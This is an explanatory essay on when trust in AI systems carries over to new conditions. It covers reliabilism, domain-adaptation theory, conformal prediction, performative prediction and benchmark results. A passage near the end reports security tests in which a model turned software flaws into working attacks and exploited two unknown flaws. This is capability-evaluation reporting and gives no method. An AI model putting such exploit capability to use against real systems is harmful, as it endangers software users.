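One formula that Buijsman cites measures the distance between two cases by dividing their difference on each variable by that variable's typical spread, then adding up the results. Suppose two loan applicants differ by ten years in age and $10,000 in income, and the typical spreads are ten years and $20,000. The distance between them is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. We could add the date as another variable, but the formula doesn't determine how many years of age should count the same as a month of calendar time. A month mattered a great deal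 during the pandemic but would matter very little in most years.

Which past cases count also depends on the variables we use to compare them. A person would say that an overturned school bus is very similar to an upright one, since both are school buses. By that standard, the classifier's failures on overturned buses count against its verdict on an upright one. They may not count if we compare pixels, because the two pictures may be far apart.

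A vendor has an incentive to pick a narrow range of cases where its system did well. Buijsman's rule against choosing the range by looking at successes would forbid this, but someone has to enforce it. The buyer or a regulator could do this most simply by writing down which cases count before seeing the results. Doctors or other specialists would have to help, because they know which differences between cases tend to matter in their field, but they may still miss differences that affect the software's performance.

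### Past success on its own

These proposals all assume that success in the right set of cases would justify trust. Duede calls this "brute inductive" reasoning and denies that it justifies trust in neural networks. He argues that the record of deep learning as a whole is weak evidence, partly because nobody knows how many attempts to train a model have failed. A particular model's test score is better evidence, but people can't use it to distinguish that model from others that score equally well and go wrong in use. They could discard the bad candidates if they could read the rules each model had learned, but with opaque models they usually can't.

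Nelson Goodman set out an older form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The record therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the first implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be green and the second that they will be blue. Examining more green emeralds before the date can't show which claim is right, because each one fits both.

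Something like Goodman's puzzle arises with classifiers, even though the puzzle looks contrived. Grote and colleagues describe a model trained to tell wolves from huskies that relied on snow in the background. On pictures where wolves appear in snow and huskies do not, "it recognises wolves" and "it recognises snow" fit the record equally well. Similarly, every good forecast of 2019 supported both "this software predicts demand" and "this software predicts demand when there is no pandemic".

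Goodman answered that we may project regularities stated in "entrenched" terms, which are terms that people have often projected before, such as "green". This helps less with neural networks. Tiny changes to an image can fool them, and according to Grote and colleagues, the most common explanation is that they use predictive features that humans cannot perceive. People have no words for these features, so there are no terms for them that could be entrenched.

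Duede's argument seems strongest against laboratory tests. A model that has been used at many hospitals for three years, with its results checked, has had plenty of chances to show faults that the original test could not reveal. That record is a better reason for trust than a high test score, but the hospitals still can't infer from it what will happen after a change that none of them has yet been through.

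### Adding other kinds of evidence

Computational reliabilism is an attempt to keep the reliabilist idea while drawing on more than a success rate. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed it for computer simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to check. On this view, a person is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, and scientists have four sources of evidence that it is:

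- **Verification and validation:** they check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- **Robustness analysis:** they check whether quite different models give the same result. For example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when infections would peak, though one had 5% to 10% more of the population affected.
- **A history of successes and failures:** they draw on what has worked in earlier projects.
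- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the assumptions and say what range of results would be believable.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and expands the sources into a longer list of "reliability indicators". One example shows why Durán wants more than accuracy. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and it scored about 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Durán argues that this did not justify believing that a particular person was a criminal, because the classifier had no connection with what is known about crime. The score also gives little reason to expect the same success with new photographs, since nothing known about crime explains why the pattern the network found should hold.

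Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. He cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and had some success in the American market. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched the local doctors' best judgement. (This disagreement removed a main reason for trusting Watson there, though it doesn't prove that Watson was wrong.) Durán also denies that any set of indicators makes a claim of reliability "eternally warranted".

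*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) applies the theory to a person and an AI system working together. It treats their joint work as one process, which stays the same when different qualified people carry it out on different cases, as long as the task, the way of working and the AI system don't change. This gives a partial answer to the generality problem. Taken literally, it means that a vendor's update creates a new process with no record, which seems too strict for a trivial update. A new mix of patients leaves the process the same, though it may now be less reliable.

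The evidence from the four original indicators seems to survive each of the five kinds of change roughly as follows.

| Does it still support trust after... | a new task? | a new mix of cases? | new right answers? | an update to the system? | new users or stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Validation** | No | Partly, if there are results for each kind of case | No | Not until someone repeats it | Partly |
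| **Robustness tests** | No | Yes, within the range tested | Seldom | Not until someone repeats them | Only if the tests varied these |
| **History of use** | Weakly | Yes, if earlier cases were as varied | No | Weakly | Only if earlier use was similar |
| **Expert practice** | Only within the experts' field | Often | Often, after a delay | Weakly | Only if the experts stay involved |

None of the four works well when the task changes. Durán and Formanek themselves warn that a method that has succeeded in one domain may be unreliable in a completely different one. A change in the mix of cases is less of a problem. A hospital with separate figures for routine and unusual scans can recalculate the overall figure for its own patients, as long as each separate figure still holds.

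Validation and expert practice have nearly opposite weaknesses. After an update, engineers can rerun the old test, perhaps in an afternoon, while a doctor's feel for the old version's mistakes may now mislead her. When the right answers change, rerunning an old test gives false reassurance. A model that had learned the early symptoms of COVID-19 would keep passing a test from 2020 long after the virus had mutated and the symptoms had changed. Doctors who treat patients every week have some chance of noticing the difference.

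The software may remain just as accurate when its users change or the stakes rise, but the hospital may need to retest how well people work with it, or lower the threshold for a warning if missing a case now does more harm.

Ferrario and colleagues list further indicators that are directly relevant to change, including monitoring after installation, records of which version is in use, and telling users about updates. Unlike a past test, these keep providing new evidence, but only if someone does the monitoring. Grote and colleagues make a related objection to the whole theory, arguing that its appeals to history and expertise assume a field already has settled standards for using AI systems. In medicine and criminal justice, these systems have disrupted the old standards, and people still disagree about how far a judge should rely on a risk score.

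### Regularity and feedback

The experts' own judgement needs justification too. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with good feedback. Firefighters and experienced nurses often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally do not, however confident they feel.

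Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he built up an excellent track record by infecting them.

Both conditions apply to AI systems, with some differences. A neural network may find weak regularities that people miss, but it needs regularities too. It gets its feedback in training, and unless its developers retrain it, it usually learns nothing from its mistakes in use. After a change, much therefore depends on how quickly the people around the system learn the right answers. When the pandemic began, retailers could compare forecasts with real orders within days, but a hospital may learn of a missed fracture only months later, if at all.

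### Knowing why it works

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. So people can have good reason to rely on something without knowing why it works. When conditions change, though, knowing why it works can help them judge whether it will still work, which a success rate alone can't do.

Durán describes a model that predicted risk in patients with pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, and the data supported this because those patients were receiving different care from the others. If a hospital used the model to decide who could safely go home, it might withhold the care that had kept those patients safe. Another thousand correct predictions made while they were still receiving that care would not have revealed this danger.

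Here, knowing about the patients and their treatment is more useful than knowing how the software works internally. Durán makes a similar point about the criminal-faces classifier, whose developers could trace which facial features produced each output and still have no reason to think that those features indicate criminality. Looking inside a model can help, as it did with the snow behind the wolves, because it shows which pattern the model uses. Someone must still ask why that pattern holds in the world and whether it will continue to hold. Grote and colleagues add that the methods for explaining a model's outputs can be wrong and sometimes give conflicting explanations.

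Knowing why a system has worked therefore seems to justify trust through more changes than knowing only that it has worked, but only as far as the explanation is correct and covers what has changed. A hospital that knows about the special care for asthma knows it must retest the pneumonia model before changing that care, and that repainting the ward is unlikely to matter. If it knew only the model's accuracy, it would have to retest after every change or guess which ones were harmless.

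## What mathematics says about carrying accuracy to new conditions

A hospital that wants to avoid retesting its software after every change needs to know which changes leave an old test result valid. Mathematicians have partly answered this question, starting with what a test establishes when nothing changes.

### What a held-out test guarantees

In a held-out test, developers try a system on cases that they did not use to build it. Suppose they draw n cases at random from a distribution, meaning a population of possible cases together with how common each one is. The share that the system gets right will probably be close to its true accuracy on the whole distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, puts numbers on "probably" and "close":

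Pr(measured accuracy is off by m or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2nm²)

Setting m to 0.03 and the right-hand side to 0.05 shows that about 2,050 cases are enough to be 95% sure of a margin of three percentage points. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases. The calculation does not depend on how the system works, so it applies to an opaque neural network as much as to a formula on paper.

Grote and colleagues explain that developers who choose a model by its score on the test cases will overestimate its accuracy. If a vendor tries 20 versions on the same cases and advertises the best one, it needs about 3,700 cases for the three-point margin to hold for all 20. Even a properly used test can mislead if the cases drawn happen to be unrepresentative, though this seldom happens when there are many cases.

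The guarantee covers only the distribution that the test cases came from. A system that got 90% of 2,050 random scans right at one hospital could get every scan wrong at another without contradicting the theorem.

### Reweighting an old test

We have to separate two things that might have changed at the second hospital. If x is what the system receives about a case and y is the right answer, the probability of meeting a case x with answer y is P(x) × P(y | x), where P(x) is how common such inputs are and P(y | x) is how often that answer is right for them. Covariate shift changes only P(x), while concept drift changes P(y | x).

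Let a(x) be the probability that the system is right about input x. It depends only on the system's answer to x and on P(y | x), so under covariate shift it stays the same. Therefore:

old accuracy = Σ P_old(x) a(x)

new accuracy = Σ P_new(x) a(x) = Σ P_old(x) w(x) a(x), where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the first form of the new-accuracy formula for a classifier's error. With the last form, the hospital can reuse an old test by counting each old test case w(x) times. To find these weights, it needs to know only which cases now arrive, not their correct answers.

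| Type of scan | Share of the test | Share at the new hospital | Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 96% |
| Rib | 30% | 30% | 1 | 90% |
| Spine | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 75% |

The software scored 90% on the test, and the formula predicts 83.7% at the new hospital. The new estimate is less precise because it gives heavy weight to the spine scans, which were few in the test. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a common rule of thumb for this loss, which is to divide the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. If the test had 1,000 scans, the result is about 610, meaning the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 610 equally weighted scans.

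The formula fails if the new hospital treats a kind of case that the test didn't include. Suppose a tenth of its scans are of children, the test included none, and spine scans make up 40% instead of 50%. The weight for children's scans would be 10% divided by zero. The other three types contribute 76.2 points of accuracy and children's scans could contribute anything from zero to ten, so the total lies between 76.2% and 86.2%. Without further assumptions, the hospital can narrow that interval only by testing the software on children's scans.

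The formula also fails if the right answers have changed. Suppose the new hospital wants the software to mark old, healed fractures of the spine, which the first hospital ignored. The scans look the same as before. If the software now gets only 55% of spine scans right, its overall accuracy is 73.7%, but the formula still gives 83.7%. Counting the incoming scans would not reveal the mistake.

Whether a change is purely covariate shift can depend on how finely we describe the cases. The new hospital's spine patients might be older than those in the test and have thinner bones, which would make them harder to diagnose. Splitting the spine scans by age could fix this, but it would leave fewer test cases of each type and more types with none. People face the same trade-off when they choose a reference class.

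Someone who knows only roughly how the mix has changed can still calculate a worst-case error. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, notes that the error can grow at most k-fold if no kind of case has become more than k times as common and the right answers are unchanged. In the table k is 2.5, so an error of 10% can become at most 25%. If some rare kind of case had become 20 times as common, the limit would be 200%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

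### A limit on the error when answers may change

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit that doesn't require the right answers to stay the same. It concerns yes-or-no questions. Let h be the rule by which the system turns inputs into answers, and let H be the set of rules its developers were choosing from. Then:

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ

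In words, the error in the new setting is at most the old error, plus a distance between the settings, plus the error of the best single rule for both. (The full theorem adds a term for estimating the distance from a limited number of cases.)

The distance d between the old and new settings depends on how often pairs of rules in H disagree with each other in each setting. The largest difference between a pair's two disagreement rates, over all pairs, is ½ d. Measuring this doesn't require knowing the right answers. In practice, engineers can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and the better it succeeds, the further apart the settings are.

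The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors in the two settings for any single rule in H. The proof compares h with h*, the rule that has this smallest sum. Whenever h is wrong in the new setting, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. They disagree at most ½ d more often in the new setting than in the old one. In the old setting they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_old(h) + ε_old(h*) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

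If the old error is 10%, ½ d is 4% and λ is 3%, the new error is at most 17%. But λ includes h*'s error in the new setting, and nobody can measure that without cases from that setting whose right answers are known. A hospital that had enough of these cases could test its software on them and wouldn't need the bound.

The hospital also can't assume that λ is small just because the inputs look alike. Suppose the inputs are identical in the two settings but every right answer has flipped. The distance between the inputs is zero, but any rule that is right about a case in one setting is wrong about it in the other, so λ is 100%, and a system with a perfect record now gets everything wrong. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that removing all distance between the inputs may not be enough. Adding rules to H doesn't help much either, because it can lower λ but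 can also raise d.

So people have to argue for a small λ from what they know about the subject. Ben-David, Blitzer and their co-authors do this for spam filters, on the grounds that email users generally agree about what is spam. One could argue similarly for fresh fractures, which presumably look much the same in neighbouring cities. The argument would have been wrong for the symptoms of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2022.

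### What unlabelled cases cannot reveal

New cases without answers are usually easy to get. A hospital has each scan as soon as a technician takes it, but may wait months to learn whether the software was right. It would be useful if enough unlabelled cases could replace labelled ones.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that complete knowledge of the old cases, including their answers, and of the new inputs is not in general enough to determine a system's accuracy on the new cases. That also requires an assumption that determines how the answers depend on the inputs in the new setting. Estimating accuracy is therefore, in general, as hard as finding the best possible rule for the new cases.

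In a simplified version of their example, a program calls patients ill whenever they have a certain marker in their blood. Of 1,000 past patients, 500 were ill, and 450 of them had the marker. Of the 500 healthy patients, 200 had it. The program was correct for 750 patients. Among new patients, 800 of every 1,000 have the marker, up from 650.

Perhaps family doctors have started referring people because they have the marker. A patient with the marker is then as likely to be ill as before (covariate shift), and the program's accuracy falls to about 72.5%. Or perhaps there is an epidemic, and more patients are ill, but ill and healthy people each have the marker as often as before (label shift). In that case 800 of every 1,000 patients are ill and accuracy rises to 84%. The hospital could find out which explanation is right by diagnosing some of the patients in another way, or perhaps by telephoning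 the family doctors. More blood tests will not help, because exactly 800 patients would have the marker under either explanation.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical way to estimate accuracy. If a system was wrong on 10% of old cases, they find the level of confidence that 10% of old cases fell below. If 18% of new cases fall below the same level, they estimate an error of 18%. On a range of standard datasets, this was two to four times more accurate than earlier methods. By their own proof it must fail for some changes. Software that ignores healed fractures would stay just as confident when a hospital began to count them. (How far real models lose accuracy on new data is a matter for experiment.)

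Retraining a system without correct answers from the new conditions has similar limits. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied three assumptions: that the inputs are similar in both settings, that some rule does well in both, and that the right answer for each input stays the same. They proved that the third can't make up for the lack of either of the others. They also found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting the training cases greatly improves the result in one and makes it much worse in the other.

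Ben-David and Urner made much stronger assumptions in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. They assumed that the right answers stay the same, that no input becomes more than twice as common, and that the engineers know a very simple set of rules that includes a perfect one for the new setting. There are still problems that no method can reliably solve unless the total number of old and new cases is at least roughly the square root of the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels, with at most 5% error and 95% confidence, that is about a million billion cases.

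This is a worst case, in which two nearly identical pictures may have unrelated answers. Most real problems are easier. If similar cases usually have the same answer, engineers can give each new case the answer of the most similar old one. Ben-David's lecture slides state a theorem that the expected error is then at most about twice the lowest achievable, given enough old cases. The number needed may still be large. With ten measurements per case, halving the part of the error limit that depends on the number of cases requires 2,048 times as many cases.

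Newer papers find the same limit with different arguments. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes points on a plane that could be classified by either their horizontal or their vertical position. Labelled old points and unlabelled new ones can't show which position to use, however many there are, just as pictures of wolves in snow couldn't show whether a model had learned to recognise wolves or snow. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that output a set of possible answers. It also explains that other papers can report success without new labels because each assumes something that narrows down what the new setting could be.

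### Causal diagrams

In the example of the blood marker, the hospital could have predicted the program's accuracy if it had known why more patients had the marker. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a way of writing such reasons down and calculating with them. In Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, the first example is a randomised trial of a treatment in Los Angeles. Researchers want to know how well the treatment would work in New York, where people are older on average. With recovery as the outcome, the diagram for the trial is:

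S → age → recovery ← treatment

Each arrow in the diagram runs from a cause to its effect, and S stands for whatever makes the two cities different. S points to age, which means that the cities differ in how old people are. The most important part of the diagram is the missing arrow from S to recovery, which means that people of the same age respond to treatment alike in both cities.

With that assumption, we can calculate New York's recovery rate by averaging the rates for each age group, weighted by the city's own ages. Nobody has measured those rates in New York, but because there is no arrow from S to recovery, we can use the ones from the Los Angeles trial. For example, if 80% of younger patients and 50% of older ones recover with treatment, and 70% of people in Los Angeles are younger, the overall rate there is 71%. If only 40% of people in New York are younger, the rate there should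 be 62%.

This is the reweighting formula again, but the diagram also shows when not to use it. Suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. Skill depends on age and has no effect of its own on recovery. If New Yorkers are more skilled only because they learn languages younger, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the 71% needs no correction and reweighting by skill would make it wrong. If they are more skilled because they are older, the 71% does need correcting. The recorded data can be the same in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that "transportability is a causal, not statistical notion". A result is transportable if it can validly be carried from one population to another.

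Jalaldoust and colleagues apply such diagrams to the error of a classifier. In one of their examples, the right answer depends on ten yes-or-no causes and on a hidden factor. Another measurement tracks the hidden factor almost perfectly in two old settings, but in the new setting it is no better than tossing a coin. They compare three rules:

| What the rule uses | Error in the first old setting | Error in the second old setting | Error in the new setting |
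|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and the measurement | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A consequence of the answer | 3% | 5% | 4% |

A buyer who looked only at results from the two old settings would choose the first rule, but knowing that the measurement might behave differently elsewhere would give them reason to avoid it. The third rule is surprising because people often advise relying on causes, but the mechanism linking the answer to its consequence stayed the same in all three settings. When a diagram doesn't determine the new error exactly, Jalaldoust and colleagues' method calculates the worst error consistent with the diagram and the old data.

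A result can sometimes carry over even when every visible pattern has changed. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with three numbers. In the old setting, the right answer is the last digit of the first number minus the second, with occasional errors. In the new setting, the third number replaces the first. No statistical relation between the three numbers and the answer holds in both settings, but someone who knows that the answer is still a subtraction, and which numbers go into it, can reuse all the old data without any new labels. If the operation itself might have changed in any way, the old data don't help, and only labelled new cases reduce the error.

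The weak point is obtaining the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that it is harder to know which mechanisms two populations share than to know the causes within one of them. Doctors can make a fair attempt at drawing the diagram for a risk score built from age, blood pressure and a few test results. Nobody can draw the arrows for a neural network that reads millions of pixels, though people can still use a diagram to reason about the patients, the scanners and the definition of a fracture.

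### Wider answers under a known shift

In conformal prediction, a system gives a set or range of answers instead of a single answer. This is less precise, but the set or range is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose a program predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and its developers measure its error on each of 99 past patients they did not use in training. If the 90th smallest error was three days, they can give each new patient a range of the prediction plus or minus three days. If the next patient comes from the same distribution, the error for that patient is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the range has at least a 90% chance of containing the actual length of stay. As with the held-out test, this guarantee doesn't depend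 on how the program works.

The argument no longer holds when the mix of patients changes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, gives the example of two groups, one easier to predict than the other. If the easier group was more common among past patients than it is now, the margin will be too narrow. The remedy is to weight each past miss by w(x), as in the reweighted test, and recalculate the margin.

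Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA aerofoils, aiming for 90% coverage. Without a shift, the ranges contained the true value 90.2% of the time. When they changed the mix of cases, coverage fell to 82.2%, and weighting raised it to 90.8%. Weighting also made coverage vary more from one trial to the next, because it effectively relies on fewer cases.

The researchers knew the correct weights because they had created the shift themselves. A hospital would have to estimate them from its new patients, and *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee is exact only when the weights are known. The guarantee also requires past cases of every kind that now arrives, and it fails if the right answer for a given kind of case has changed.

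A 90% guarantee is also an average over all the sets of past patients the hospital might have drawn, so ranges based on the set it has may contain the true value less than 90% of the time. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies stricter guarantees that apply to the particular set used. In one of its examples, a rare group becomes about 21 times as common while almost everything else stays the same. Methods that scale with the largest weight then treat the past data as if it had 21 times fewer cases, which may make the ranges much wider.

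A user may be better off with a wide range than with a precise answer of unknown accuracy. If a program tells a ward manager to expect a patient to stay two to eight days, she can still trust that range, even if it is too wide to help her plan beds.

### When relying on a system changes what it predicts

In the examples so far, the system doesn't cause the change in distribution. But when people act on a prediction, they may change the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts that they are likely to default, which makes default more likely.

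"Performative Prediction" writes D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people act on a model with settings θ. The model's error must therefore be measured on D(θ), the distribution it helps to produce. Suppose 70% of one group of applicants would default if a bank treated them like everyone else. Suppose too that the bank charges the group more interest when the model predicts a default rate above 50%, and that this adds two points to the group's actual default rate for every ten points the prediction is above 50%. (This adapts a coin-tossing example from the paper, with invented figures.) The bank's first model predicts 70%, the bank acts on it, and 74% default. The bank retrains the model to predict 74%, and 74.8% default. After more rounds, the model predicts 75% and 75% default.

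Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it. A loan officer who checks its record will find it perfectly calibrated, but five percentage points of the default rate exist only because the bank acted on its predictions. The stable model also doesn't minimise error. The bank would get a lower average squared error, the usual measure, by predicting about 83%. That prediction would be too high, since only 77% would then default, but pushing more of these applicants into default makes the group easier to predict.

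Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the measure of error is well behaved and a small change to the model has only a limited effect on the world, and that it can fail if any of their conditions is missing. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of methods that update a model as data arrive, those whose average regret shrinks to zero, will reach stability without any condition on how people respond. But a stable model can still do harm, as the bank's does.

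Performativity also undermines the held-out test. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) points out that the distribution a model will face is settled only once someone chooses the model, so developers can't draw random test cases from it beforehand. The paper finds conditions under which learning is still possible, but assumes developers know what kind of effect the model will have.

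A pilot study may misjudge how accurate a system will be in wider use, because the pilot's users may react to its predictions differently from everyone else. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how wrong a pilot can be in *Performative Learning Theory*. In the worst case, the people in the pilot behave in ways that make the predictions come true, while the wider population behaves in ways that make them false. Something like this could happen with a traffic app that predicts a jam. If only a few drivers see the prediction, the jam will occur and the app will look accurate. If every driver sees it and takes another road, there will be no jam, and the app will be wrong because so many people deferred to it.

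Rodemann and colleagues also apply their results to German employment records from 1975 to 2017. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training. If the training works, people the model rated as high-risk find jobs, which makes its predictions about them look wrong. The more people an agency trains because of the model's predictions, the weaker the guarantee about how the model will perform elsewhere. The agency therefore has to trade off acting on the predictions against learning how good they are.

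In practice, a model's own effects mix with changes that would have happened anyway. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies this combination and works out when repeated retraining can keep up with it. When a bank's loan defaults rise during a recession, the bank can't tell from the defaults alone how many its own interest rates caused. Retraining its model on those defaults would raise the predicted default risk either way, and the bank would then charge higher rates. If its rates were part of the cause, the increase would lead to more defaults.

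## Tests of AI models on new tasks, new data and new versions

A hospital can rarely prove that a system's accuracy will carry over to its own patients, because the proof requires assumptions about the new setting that the hospital can't check. It can instead look at how much accuracy real systems have lost when moved to new settings in similar ways, which researchers measure by testing the same models on old and new data.

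### Old and new data for the same task

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, so the new photographs should have been much like the old ones. Classifiers still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, apparently because its photographs were slightly harder to classify.

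In 2021, Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS, a group of ten datasets that covers larger changes of the kind that happen in practice. Its test cases include wildlife photographs from cameras in new places and tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models generally did much worse on these than on new cases from the sources they were trained on.

One cause is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that works in the test but not elsewhere, like the classifier that used snow to recognise wolves. Another is underspecification, in which many different rules fit the training data, so the data don't determine which one a model learns. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues showed this in 2020 by training the same network several times on the same data, changing only its random starting values. The copies did about equally well on an ordinary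 test of eye-disease detection, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. This supports Duede's doubts about relying on a test score alone.

More encouraging evidence comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which compared the accuracy of a wide range of models in old and new conditions, on tasks that included satellite images and wildlife photographs. Models that did better in the old conditions usually did better in the new ones too. This relationship held across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training, and it was tighter than one would expect from domain adaptation theory.

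When the relationship is this regular, a buyer can sometimes predict a system's accuracy in a new place from the results of other systems. Suppose three programs scored 80%, 85% and 90% at one hospital and 60%, 68% and 76% at another. A fourth program that scored 95% at the first hospital should score about 84% at the second. The buyer can make this prediction without testing the fourth program at the second hospital, as long as someone has tested the other three there.

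This partly supports carrying trust over to new conditions, because the better system will probably still be the better one. But it may no longer be better than its user. A doctor who is right 80% of the time had reason to defer to the 90% program at the first hospital, but not at the second, where the program scores 76%. Miller and colleagues also found a weaker correlation on some artificially distorted images and on the WILDS tissue slides, so a hospital shouldn't assume the pattern will hold.

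Old scores predict new ones well even though D'Amour's identical copies performed differently in new conditions. A collection of models that runs from poor to excellent can show a strong overall trend even if models with the same old score differ by a few points in new conditions. The trend is little help to a buyer choosing between five products that all score about 95%, for whom those few points matter most.

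### New questions for language models

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of published tests, so a high score could partly reflect memory. Testers try to rule this out by writing new questions of the same kind.

One of the largest recent drops in score was on ExploitBench, a computer security test that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that these old flaws had been in the model's training data, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws from the previous three months, all in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39% on that version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% when longer attempts were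 allowed.

Memory alone can't explain the fall from 100% to 39%. Some of the new flaws may not allow the kind of attack the test requires, which would make a perfect score impossible, and the others may be harder. As with the image classifiers, the two models kept the same ranking but not the same scores, so the 100% would have been a very poor forecast for the next month's flaws.

On factual questions, it seems to matter very little whether a model could have seen the questions before. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of factual knowledge from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company publishes some of the questions and keeps the others private. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compares the results of 86 models on the two groups. The average scores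 differ by 0.2 points, and the models' scores on the two groups have a correlation of 0.991, where 1 would be perfect. But the same people wrote both groups, so the comparison doesn't show how models do on new kinds of questions.

Testers increasingly keep their questions or answers secret. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its Intelligence Index, an average of nine tests, on questions or answers that it or its partners withhold. This guards against memorised answers, but outsiders have to trust the testers' claim that the questions are sound.

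AI systems can also do well on puzzles they have never seen. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few small coloured grids, works out the rule that changes one into another, and applies the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle uses a different rule. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of that year's competition solved 91.25% of the private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the 2025 winner. Evidence that AI systems fail under new conditions can therefore also go out of date, in this case within a year.

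### Problems that nobody had solved

A model cannot have memorised the answer to a problem if nobody knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best result had been 246 for more than a decade before the mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240. The model also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, which had not changed for more than 80 years. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra's predecessor had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding question about networks.

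Astra also did well in security tests. While OpenAI was testing it on the 20 recent flaws, it found and exploited two others that nobody had known about. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results show that such systems can be reliable on cases unlike those they learned from. They are less useful for deciding when to defer to a system. A mathematician who checks a proof line by line, or has a computer check it, believes the theorem because of the proof, not the model's record. A list of solved problems also leaves out failed attempts, so nobody can use it to calculate how likely the model's next unchecked argument is to be right.

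### How far one ability predicts another

Someone who sees a model prove theorems may conclude that it will also handle a spreadsheet or a customer's complaint. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra give that inference some support. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on every test of ability for which OpenAI published both scores. A model that improves in one area therefore tends to improve in others, although OpenAI chose which tests to publish.

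The upgrade improved scores by very different amounts on different tests. On a set of scientific research tasks that the model carries out by typing commands into a computer, the score rose from 22.4% to 64.6%. On LifeSciBench, which covers the life sciences, it rose from 59.9% to 60.3%. A biologist who knew only the first result would have expected far too much from the upgrade.

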